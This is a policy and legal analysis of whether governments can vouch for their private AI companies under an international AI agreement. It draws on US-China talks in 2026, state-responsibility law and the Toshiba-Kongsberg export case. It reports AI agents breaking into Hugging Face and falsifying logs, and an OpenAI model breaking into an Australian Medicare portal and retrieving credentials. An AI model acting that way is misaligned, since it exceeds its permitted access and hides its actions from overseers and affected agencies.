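# State control over AI companies and the credibility of national pledges

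## What a government promises when its AI industry is private

In an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), governments would make promises about work that private companies mostly do. Governments have made similar promises about chemicals, exports and pollution, and some could not make their companies comply. How much other states can rely on such a promise depends on the government's control over its companies as well as its good faith.

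Suppose the president of the United States signs an agreement with China not to train any AI model above a fixed size. The largest American training runs, the long computations that shape a model's behaviour from data, belong to about half a dozen companies. These companies have their own investors and release schedules, and none of them signed the agreement. The president has in effect promised what OpenAI, Google and their competitors will do next year, and the Chinese leader has promised the same for firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each leader has made a pledge, which is a state's promise, binding or not, that AI activity under its jurisdiction will stay within agreed limits. Each side has to judge whether the other means its pledge and can carry it out. If it doubts either, it discounts the pledge, meaning it lowers its estimate that the pledge will hold.

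### Who does the work

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. It designs the model, gathers the data, runs the training, tests the result and decides who may use it. Its staff are usually the first to learn what a new model can do, and for some months they may be the only people who know.

Many developers rent the machines they train on from cloud providers, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which own data centres and sell computing time in them. A cloud provider knows who pays and how many processors the customer occupies, but not necessarily what the customer computes. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the specialised processors that developers use, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. A chip maker knows its first buyer but can easily lose track of the chips after a resale. Some companies have more than one of these roles.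 Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing and trains frontier models.

Most proposals to limit AI start from compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Outsiders can count compute more easily than any other part of AI, either in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Researchers estimate the operations in a training run with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters in use (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations. If one chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the run takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. That many chips fill a large building, draw tens of megawatts from the grid and leave a record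 of their purchase, so they are harder to hide than a new training method, which can be sent by email.

The count measures computing effort rather than capability. As methods improve, developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute limit allows more capable models each year. The formula also leaves out the computing developers use on a model after its initial training, which has become a large part of the total.

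Counting helps little once a developer has released an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Neither the developer nor its government can recall the copies.

Any limit would need verification, meaning that one party checks whether another is keeping the agreed rules. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a data centre without anyone's permission, but a photograph of a data centre will not show what its machines are computing. The people who could tell an inspector work for a private company.

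### Cheating and failing to deliver

"Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, gives the standard account of how domestic politics affects international bargains. Putnam describes a negotiator as playing two games at once, one against the foreign government and one at home. A deal lasts only if it falls inside the "win-set", the range of agreements acceptable to the people at home whose consent matters. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word, openly or in secret, because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it meant to keep its word but cannot.

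Putnam was writing about failed ratification, but he used "ratification" broadly, to mean any domestic decision that an agreement needs to take effect. One of his examples was a debtor country whose trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that its government negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. The programme fails even though no parliament has voted it down. A laboratory that ignores or evades a limit on training would put its government in much the same position, although this stretches Putnam's argument from groups that withhold support to firms that break the law.

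Deliberate cheating and an inability to comply call for different remedies. A government that is tempted to cheat may reconsider if it expects retaliation or wants further deals with the same partner. Threats have less effect on a government that lacks the means to comply. They may push it to acquire the means, but that takes time. The two breaches can look identical to a rival, whose intelligence services may detect an oversized training run without learning the intention behind it. A government that cheated on purpose also has a strong incentive to claim that a company acted alone.

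In "On Compliance" (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that deliberate violation is the exception. They attributed much of the rest to vague treaty language, the time that large social and economic changes take, and governments' limited capacity, which was a major part of their explanation. Their point about capacity fits AI closely. Many modern treaties, they noted, bind states but aim to change the conduct of private parties, such as firms that emit a pollutant. A government can pass the required law on schedule and still lack the technical judgement, officials and money to make it work, and they thought this was true of rich countries as well as poor ones. They recommended managing compliance through openness, help and dispute settlement, with little reliance on sanctions.

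George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high but disputed what followed from it. States choose which treaties to sign, and if they mostly sign treaties that require little of them, one would expect high compliance regardless of the quality of enforcement. They proposed measuring an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a deep agreement, each party has more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so the punishment for cheating has to be heavier. Experience with shallow treaties would then be a poor guide to deep ones.

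For AI, the two arguments are less opposed than they look. A government can keep a shallow promise, such as one to exchange views on risk, without showing much control over its laboratories. A cap on training runs would be deep, because a company that exceeded it could gain a lead worth billions of dollars and its government might gain a strategic one. A deeper promise gives both the government and its companies a stronger motive to break it. So as promises deepen, the capacity that Chayes and Chayes worried about has to grow along with the punishments that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom called for.

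### Power, sight and the ability to stop

A government can vouch for a firm only if it has legal power over the firm, can see what the firm does, and can stop it in time.

Legal power means officials can give the firm an order and attach a penalty that outweighs the profit from disobeying. A voluntary commitment, like the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, does not give officials that power. Their power also ends where a company's subsidiaries, customers or data centres are in another country, whose government may give the opposite order. According to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), three US government bodies warned companies that some Chinese regulations could lead to the confiscation of their assets if they complied with American sanctions or export controls. China's commerce ministry replied that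 Washington was distorting the picture and that the regulations targeted no particular country.

A government can learn what its private AI companies are doing from company declarations, inspections, suppliers' records or employees who talk. Without that information, it may make a false statement about its industry in good faith. The consultant Paul Triolo made a version of this point about the planned US-China channel for AI incidents in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*. He said both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could they settle on a threshold for telling each other.

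How quickly a government must act depends on what it has promised to prevent. A 100-day training run leaves time for an inspection and a court order, but publishing a model's parameters may take only an afternoon. Autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, can do damage before their developer reacts. VOA cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to cover their activity. A fine two years later would punish such an event, but the government would already have broken any pledge to prevent it.

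A government needs all three, because officials cannot stop a violation if they lack the authority to act or learn of it only from the newspapers. Meeting these requirements does not show that a government is willing to keep its promise. A state with full control over its companies can still decide to cheat, but it can no longer claim that it was unable to prevent the breach, and a rival can infer more from any breach it finds. The three requirements are not specific to AI, so they also apply to past cases whose outcomes are known, such as a machine-tool exporter of the 1980s or a chemical manufacturer.

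### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed to any binding limit on AI development. In the autumn of 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and an American official described an oral understanding about military AI. The question of whether either government could hold its companies to a limit therefore concerns possible future agreements.

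China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists two AI items from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 23–25 September: a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Officials had already held a first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026). The White House announced the same two items. It also claimed an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The two governments disagreed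 only about a name, but they described the same meeting differently within a day.

By both accounts, there was little substance. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Trump did not seem to want limits. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, was somewhat more ambitious. He expected the dialogue in Shenzhen to cover shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

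Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two governments made little visible progress on the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear. That is more tentative than the September announcements, in which both governments agreed to establish a channel, though the wording comes from the newspaper rather than an official text.

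Bessent made the most specific claim a day later. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke of human control in general and mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, which also noted that Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither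 government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a firm agreement of this kind would reveal little about state control over companies, because armies take orders from their governments and a breach would usually be the government's own choice.

Trump's statements on AI regulation are mixed. He said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Before Shenzhen, VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship would allow.

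The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December 2026. Sky News Arabia reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet there for the fourth time that year. Xi's attendance is less certain than that report suggests. According to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*, Trump told journalists that China would be represented in some way but did not say at what level.

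## When a state answers in law for what a company does

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website while looking up health statistics. No public evidence suggests that the US government ordered this or knew of it. A country in Australia's position may still want to hold the United States responsible, and a country negotiating an AI agreement will want to know beforehand whether it could hold another state responsible in such a case. International law offers two arguments. The first is attribution, which treats a person's or company's conduct as the state's own. The second is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent private actors from causing harm or breaking the rules. A state that breaches this duty is responsible for failing to take those steps, while the break-in remains the company's act.

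### The break-in at the Medicare portal

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website where an agency called Services Australia publishes figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had given it research questions to answer from published statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one question concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew a timeline from documents tabled in parliament, reports that the model tried to get non-public data from another agency, failed, and turned to the Medicare statistics website between about four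 and five in the morning on 19 June. It was still 18 June in California, which probably explains why Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave that date.

The model found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file. The portal held non-sensitive information, and officials did not believe the model had reached personal data, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

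OpenAI noticed the incident only in August, when it reviewed old training runs after July's Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff began to examine the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived, Information Age reported. Australia depended on OpenAI for most of what it knew, and OpenAI's account changed. The email said the company had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By the end of the month, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, according to IT-Online.

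Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and complained about the delay and manner of the notice, according to WSVN's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. Published accounts mention no request to the US government, although Australia may have made one privately. At the United Nations that week, Australia and more than 20 other countries called for global AI standards, while President Trump attacked calls to slow AI down, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026).

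OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that he also called the company's disclosures "voluntary actions" and said it had been trying to work out a standard for them. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

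In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. It plans to legislate in 2027 and create a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. They ask the government to "consider" mandatory reporting and to explore a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a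 crime.

Australia can deal with OpenAI directly because the company wants to do business there. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so the Chinese government lacks that leverage. If an American laboratory broke an agreement between the United States and China, the Chinese government would have to take its complaint to the US government.

### Could the break-in count as an American act?

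The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the main rules on attribution in its Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

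Australia would have trouble showing a breach even if it could attribute the intrusion to a state. It would probably have to argue that the intrusion violated its sovereignty, and governments disagree about when a remote intrusion does that. France has said that a state's unauthorised intrusion into French systems can violate sovereignty, while Britain has denied that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such operations. An agreement that capped AI training runs would remove this problem, since a run above the cap would plainly be a breach if it could be attributed to the state.

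Article 5 applies to companies that a state's law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. The Commission's examples include private firms that guard prisoners and airlines that carry out immigration checks. OpenAI was training a model to find statistics, which involves no public power. But if Congress appointed a laboratory to inspect its competitors' models and decide which ones they could release, the laboratory's decisions as an inspector would be acts of the United States, even if it exceeded its authority. Its own training runs would not be.

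Article 8 applies to people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, set the standard in Nicaragua v. United States (1986). The United States had armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own acts, including mining Nicaraguan waters and supporting the rebels, but not for the contras' abuses of civilians. Even decisive American help with money, training, targets and planning was not enough to attribute those abuses to the United States, because Nicaragua had to prove that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

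The International Court of Justice confirmed the "effective control" test in the Bosnian Genocide case (2007), in which Bosnia sought to hold Serbia responsible for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used a looser test, "overall control" of an armed group, in its Tadić judgment of 1999. The International Court rejected that test for state responsibility and required proof that the state had given instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which violations occurred. It found that Bosnia had not supplied this proof.

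A commercial laboratory's conduct normally fails the test because the government does not run the particular operation. Washington can restrict OpenAI's exports and buy its products without deciding what a model does on a given occasion. According to the Commission's commentary, even state ownership is not enough by itself, which matters for Chinese developers with state shareholders. Washington accuses Chinese firms of copying American models, and it would face the same obstacle if it tried to attribute that copying to Beijing. In the Medicare case, OpenAI says that even it did not authorise the model's actions, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, accepted that the agent "wasn't asked to" break in, WSVN reported. FBC News reported that rogue agents also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes American direction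 still less plausible.

If a US government laboratory had been training the same model, the break-in would very probably have counted as an American act. The laboratory would be an organ of the state, and the articles do not generally require that a state intended the result. A government that takes over AI development therefore takes on a legal risk that it avoids by leaving the work to companies. Ordinary regulation does not create this risk, because the power to license or fine a company falls well short of effective control over its operations.

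Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own afterwards. In the Tehran hostages case (1980), the International Court found that the militants who seized the American embassy in November 1979 were not acting for Iran at first. Their continuing occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and Iranian authorities decided to maintain it. No American official is known to have done anything similar after the Medicare break-in, and declining to punish OpenAI would not by itself amount to adoption. A government would come much closer if it discovered an illegal training run, defended it in public and took the model for its intelligence services.

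### What due diligence requires

When a company's conduct cannot be attributed to a state, the injured state can still complain about what the other government itself did or failed to do. Corfu Channel (1949) concerned two British destroyers that struck mines in Albanian waters, with the loss of more than forty sailors. The International Court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known of them and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

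The court did not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. But it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the place where Britain would have had to look for direct proof. A government that suspects an illegal training run in a rival's data centre would be in a similar position. It could point to chip purchases and electricity use, and argue that the rival's officials must have known what the chips and electricity were for.

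Pulp Mills (2010) concerned industrial plants that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The International Court of Justice said that due diligence involves adopting suitable rules, enforcing them with a certain vigilance and monitoring private operators. It also required states to assess the environmental impact of industrial projects that might cause significant harm across a border. Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina properly before authorising the work, but Argentina did not prove that Uruguay had breached its duty to prevent pollution. For AI, a comparable duty might oblige a government to assess a dangerous training run and notify other states before it starts. That could be more useful to a rival than a claim for damages afterwards.

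A 2011 advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gives the most detailed account of how the duty applies to companies. A company may mine the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island country with about 10,000 people, had sponsored a company's application and worried about damages it could not afford. The chamber advised that a sponsoring state must make the best possible efforts to secure the company's compliance but does not have to guarantee it. A contract with the company is not enough, so the state needs laws, administrative measures and enforcement. If it has all of these and the company still causes damage, the state is not liable. The chamber recognised that some damage might then go uncompensated, and suggested a trust fund.

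The standard also changes with circumstances. The chamber said that riskier activities call for more care and that measures that were once sufficient may become inadequate as knowledge improves. In Bosnian Genocide, the International Court linked the duty to prevent genocide to a state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. Serbia had close ties to the Bosnian Serb forces and did nothing to restrain them, so the court found that Serbia had breached that duty, although the massacre itself was not attributable to Serbia. But the court awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the killing. A claimant in an AI case could also struggle to prove that better supervision would have stopped a laboratory.

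Poorer states do not escape the duty altogether. The seabed chamber refused to give developing countries a generally lower standard because it feared that companies would set up in the states with the weakest rules. AI developers could likewise build their data centres in such states. The International Court allowed more for differences in means in its climate opinion of July 2025. It described a stringent duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, but said that the measures a state must take depend partly on its capabilities. It added that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. Advisory opinions do not bind states, though this one was unanimous and later courts are likely to give it weight.

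A due diligence claim against the United States over the Medicare portal would still be weak. The intrusion came before the Hugging Face affair made the danger widely known, and nothing published shows that the US government knew of the intrusion while it was happening. The duty to prevent harm across borders generally concerns significant harm, and Albanese called the direct implications "minor", according to Information Age. A similar intrusion today would be harder to excuse. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, Information Age reported, so the risk is now foreseeable. The United States also has more influence over frontier developers than any other country, and Australia could ask how the US government had used that influence since.

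Even diligent supervision can fail. A government may license large training runs, employ competent inspectors and prosecute offenders, and a laboratory may still disguise one prohibited run as several smaller ones. If the inspectors could not reasonably have discovered the deception, the government has kept its promise of due diligence, but the prohibited model still exists and the rival state has to deal with it.

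### Whether states already have a duty to regulate AI

The lawyers Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the danger of human extinction legally obliges governments to regulate AI now, even without a new treaty. They cite warnings from many AI experts that this danger is more than trivial. They then apply the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious and irreversible harm. They combine this principle with human rights law, which already requires states to protect the right to life, including from threats that private actors create.

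Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias made a narrower argument about computer networks in *"Cyber Due Diligence"* (2021). They found that a patchwork of older duties, including the one in Corfu Channel, already applies to cyberspace, although no single rule was made for it. Their argument fits the Medicare case better because it does not depend on an estimate of extinction risk.

The broader argument is open to several objections. The legal status of the precautionary principle is disputed, and in 2011 the seabed chamber spoke only of a trend towards making it customary law. Human rights duties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction, so an American duty to protect Americans gives Beijing little to enforce. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights. A general duty to regulate also does not specify what the rules must contain,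 so a government could claim to have met it with a modest reporting rule.

Governments have been wary of the narrower argument too. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed a commitment not to knowingly allow cyber attacks from one's territory, but only as a voluntary norm. In 2020 Israel and New Zealand both expressed doubts that a binding rule had formed. Australia's position, published in 2017, is that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful cyber operation from its territory if it knows about the operation and is able to stop it. Australia also conceded that no state can reasonably prevent every misuse of its networks. The United States did little wrong in June by Australia's standard.

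The existing duty is best established where a government knows of a serious danger to another country and can stop it. There is much less support, in what states have done or accepted, for a duty to cap AI training in advance. A claim based on either duty would also be hard to bring to court, because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the mid-1980s, during the Nicaragua case.

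### Stricter wording for an AI agreement

States can agree by treaty to stronger obligations than general law imposes, as they did for space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space activity for states, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies. It makes states internationally responsible for their "national activities" in space, including those of private entities, and requires the appropriate state to authorise and continuously supervise private activities. Many lawyers read this as attributing private space activity to the state automatically, so that a claimant need not prove instructions or effective control. Others read it as a duty to make sure that companies follow the treaty.

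The legal responsibility of states did not prevent the American start-up Swarm Technologies from launching four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket in January 2018. The US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it doubted that tracking systems could follow such small objects. Swarm later agreed to pay $900,000 in a settlement. On the stricter reading of Article VI, the United States was responsible for the satellites even though its own regulator had refused to approve them.

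An AI agreement with this wording would make each government responsible for every training run by its companies, however hard it had tried to supervise them and even if a company had defied it. Its rival would therefore not have to find out whether a breach was voluntary. Governments would probably demand much more control over their laboratories before they signed, and some would refuse to sign. The drafters would also have to decide which country's activity a training run is when an American company rents a data centre in the Persian Gulf, since the space treaty does not define "national activities". A cap on training would not cover an incident like the one in Australia, where the violation was the agent's actions, so the parties would need a separate rule against intrusions.

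UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective" domestic laws that prohibit non-state actors from acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control related materials and exports. The council adopted it a few months after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology was exposed. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires its members to pass laws, but the resolution binds all UN members whether or not they agreed to it. Some states objected that fifteen council members were making law for everyone else.

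The United States and China could each veto a Security Council resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1540, so neither could use one to bind the other against its will. If they agreed, they could extend a common rule to countries where developers might otherwise move. Each could also check whether the other had passed the necessary law without waiting for a company to break it. Enforcement is harder to judge from outside. Under Resolution 1540, states report on their own measures to a committee that has no power to punish them, and the resolution does not define the "appropriate effective" measures it requires.

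The wordings would produce different results if an AI agreement capped the size of training runs:

| Wording | The state has passed no law, and no company has exceeded the cap | The state enforces a good law, but a company secretly exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Probably a breach, because suitable rules are part of the duty | No breach if supervision was adequate |
| Outer Space Treaty | A breach once companies do covered training without authorisation | A breach by the state, on the stricter reading |
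| Resolution 1540 | A breach once the time allowed for legislation has passed | No breach if the law and its enforcement were effective |

Under the general law of treaties, a state may suspend an agreement in response to a material breach by the other side. If a treaty requires only due diligence, a laboratory could train a prohibited model without its government breaching anything, and the rival state could not suspend its own limits on that ground. Negotiators could add a clause that applies whenever a company exceeds the cap, regardless of fault. It could entitle the other side to an inspection, to proof that the developer had deleted the model, or to a temporary release from its own obligations. Governments might accept this more readily than automatic responsibility for everything their companies do. But a government that wanted to escape its limits could invoke the clause by making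 a false accusation, so the parties would have to agree in advance on who establishes the facts.

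## Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg: two allies that did not police their exporters

During the Cold War the United States and its allies agreed on what their companies should not sell to the Soviet bloc, and left each government to check its own companies. Between 1982 and 1984 a Japanese manufacturer, Toshiba Machine, shipped the Soviet Union eight large machines for cutting ship propellers, with computer controls from Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker. The Japanese and Norwegian governments had promised to prevent such sales, but both approved the exports based on false papers. Japan at first told Washington that the sale had never happened.

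### An embargo without inspectors

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. By the 1980s its members were Japan and most of NATO. They kept secret lists of nuclear, military and industrial goods, and a member generally needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to a communist country. The industrial list covered "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

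CoCom operated without a treaty. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, described it as a gentlemen's agreement whose decisions were only recommendations. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff, a budget of roughly $500,000 a year and no power to punish anyone. Each member licensed, inspected and prosecuted its own exporters, and decided whether a sale needed to go before the committee.

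An earlier case had exposed the same weakness. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, asked to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because a French firm was selling similar presses. CoCom turned the American request down because France had neither submitted its own sales to the committee nor admitted to them. Cyril Bath lost the order even though its government had followed the procedure. According to Wrubel, the United States overlooked its allies' evasions before 1987 because it feared that pressure would break CoCom up. The allies also had more to lose by complying, since trade with the Soviet bloc made up a larger share of their economies.

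### The sale and the first denial

Toshiba Machine had sold machine tools to the Soviet Union and Romania since 1975 to make up for weak demand after the oil shock, according to the Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988). In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB wanted machines that could make quieter propellers, and approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. An American spy ring led by John Walker, a former navy man, had told Moscow that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise.

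Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, which used C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, to handle the export. Kongsberg's trading subsidiary agreed to supply the numerical controllers, the computers that guide the cutting tool. The companies signed the contracts in 1981.

A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool, and each of its axes is a separate movement that the computer can control. More axes allow smoother, more complicated curves. CoCom barred the sale of machines with three or more axes to the Soviet bloc, and the four that Toshiba Machine sold had nine. They cost about $17.4 million in total and stood two storeys high, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg gave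 Norway's trade ministry a matching story about the controllers. Deliveries began in December 1982. The Soviet buyers ordered another four machines with five axes each in 1983 and received them in 1984.

Kazuo Kumagai, who had managed Wako Koeki's Moscow office, wrote to CoCom in December 1985 describing the exports, and his account of the machines was accurate. Japanese officials later said he had first asked for money to keep quiet. Wrubel reported that Pentagon officials said they had worked out the sale from a series of clues, not from a letter.

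The Japanese government looked into the allegation, apparently relying on the companies, and found nothing wrong. The Tokyo District Court later found that the companies had agreed to destroy documents and send MITI a false report. American officials took their evidence to Tokyo in December 1986, and Japan soon declared the case closed. It opened a second investigation only in April 1987, at American urging, according to a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). By the end of that month, a Detroit newspaper had published the story and Japanese police had raided 14 offices and homes. The police arrested two Toshiba Machine managers in May.

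### What the two governments could have known

Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1987 that Japan had 30 people to oversee 200,000 export licences a year, and that 20 of them had joined only after the scandal broke. On his figures, the original ten officials each had about 80 applications every working day. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied Japan's export controls in 1990, put the staff at 40 in early 1987, probably because it counted more kinds of work. On that figure, each official had about 20 applications a day. Norway had six licensing officials, while the United States had about 620 people in licensing, inspection and enforcement.

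Short staffing explains only part of the failure. In 1989 Japan processed more than 320,000 applications, a little over 2,000 of them for communist destinations, according to Nomos. MITI also issued about 4,000 certificates that year confirming that goods fell outside the controls, and Toshiba Machine had used such a certificate for its propeller machines. If the proportions were similar in 1981, even ten officials would have had only one or two of these sensitive cases each per working day. They could have examined them closely by spending less time on shipments to friendly countries.

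The Tokyo court found that MITI's officials assumed export applications were true except in special cases, and that they trusted a large trading company such as C. Itoh. No official noticed that the machine leaving the port differed from the one on the permit. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers went to the Soviet Union six times to install them, according to press reports that Wrubel cited. An inspector who visited the factory during those months might have asked why a supposedly simple machine needed so much attention. Japanese newspapers also alleged that a MITI official had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get around the rules. The court, however, described the company as having deceived the ministry's officials.

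MITI's legal power was also doubtful. In 1969 it had refused to let a trade association take 19 items to an exhibition in China, and the Tokyo District Court ruled the refusal illegal. Japanese law at the time allowed export restrictions only for economic reasons, and the court held that CoCom's purposes were strategic. MITI went on applying CoCom's lists for another 18 years, and exporters rarely challenged it. So Japan kept its promise to its allies largely because its companies chose to cooperate. The law did not punish attempted violations, and Nomos found no more than three public prosecutions in the 35 years before the Toshiba case.

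The Norwegian state owned Kongsberg, but that did not keep ministers informed of what the company's sales staff were doing. According to King's College London, Kongsberg's links to the state also made investigators reluctant to look further into what its management knew.

The Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, and that many had gone to military plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The police also said that American companies might have broken the rules, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The 140 machines probably include some simpler ones that CoCom allowed, but at least half a dozen governments seem to have missed or ignored parts of the same trade.

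### Light sentences and stricter laws

In March 1988 the Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, about 0.05% of what the first four machines had cost. It gave the two managers suspended prison sentences of ten months and one year. The time limit for prosecuting the export of the propeller machines had expired, so the convictions covered only replacement parts and software that the company sent in the summer of 1984. The limit was three years and the last nine-axis machine had left Japan in about June 1983, so prosecutors still had about six months to bring charges over that shipment when Kumagai wrote his letter.

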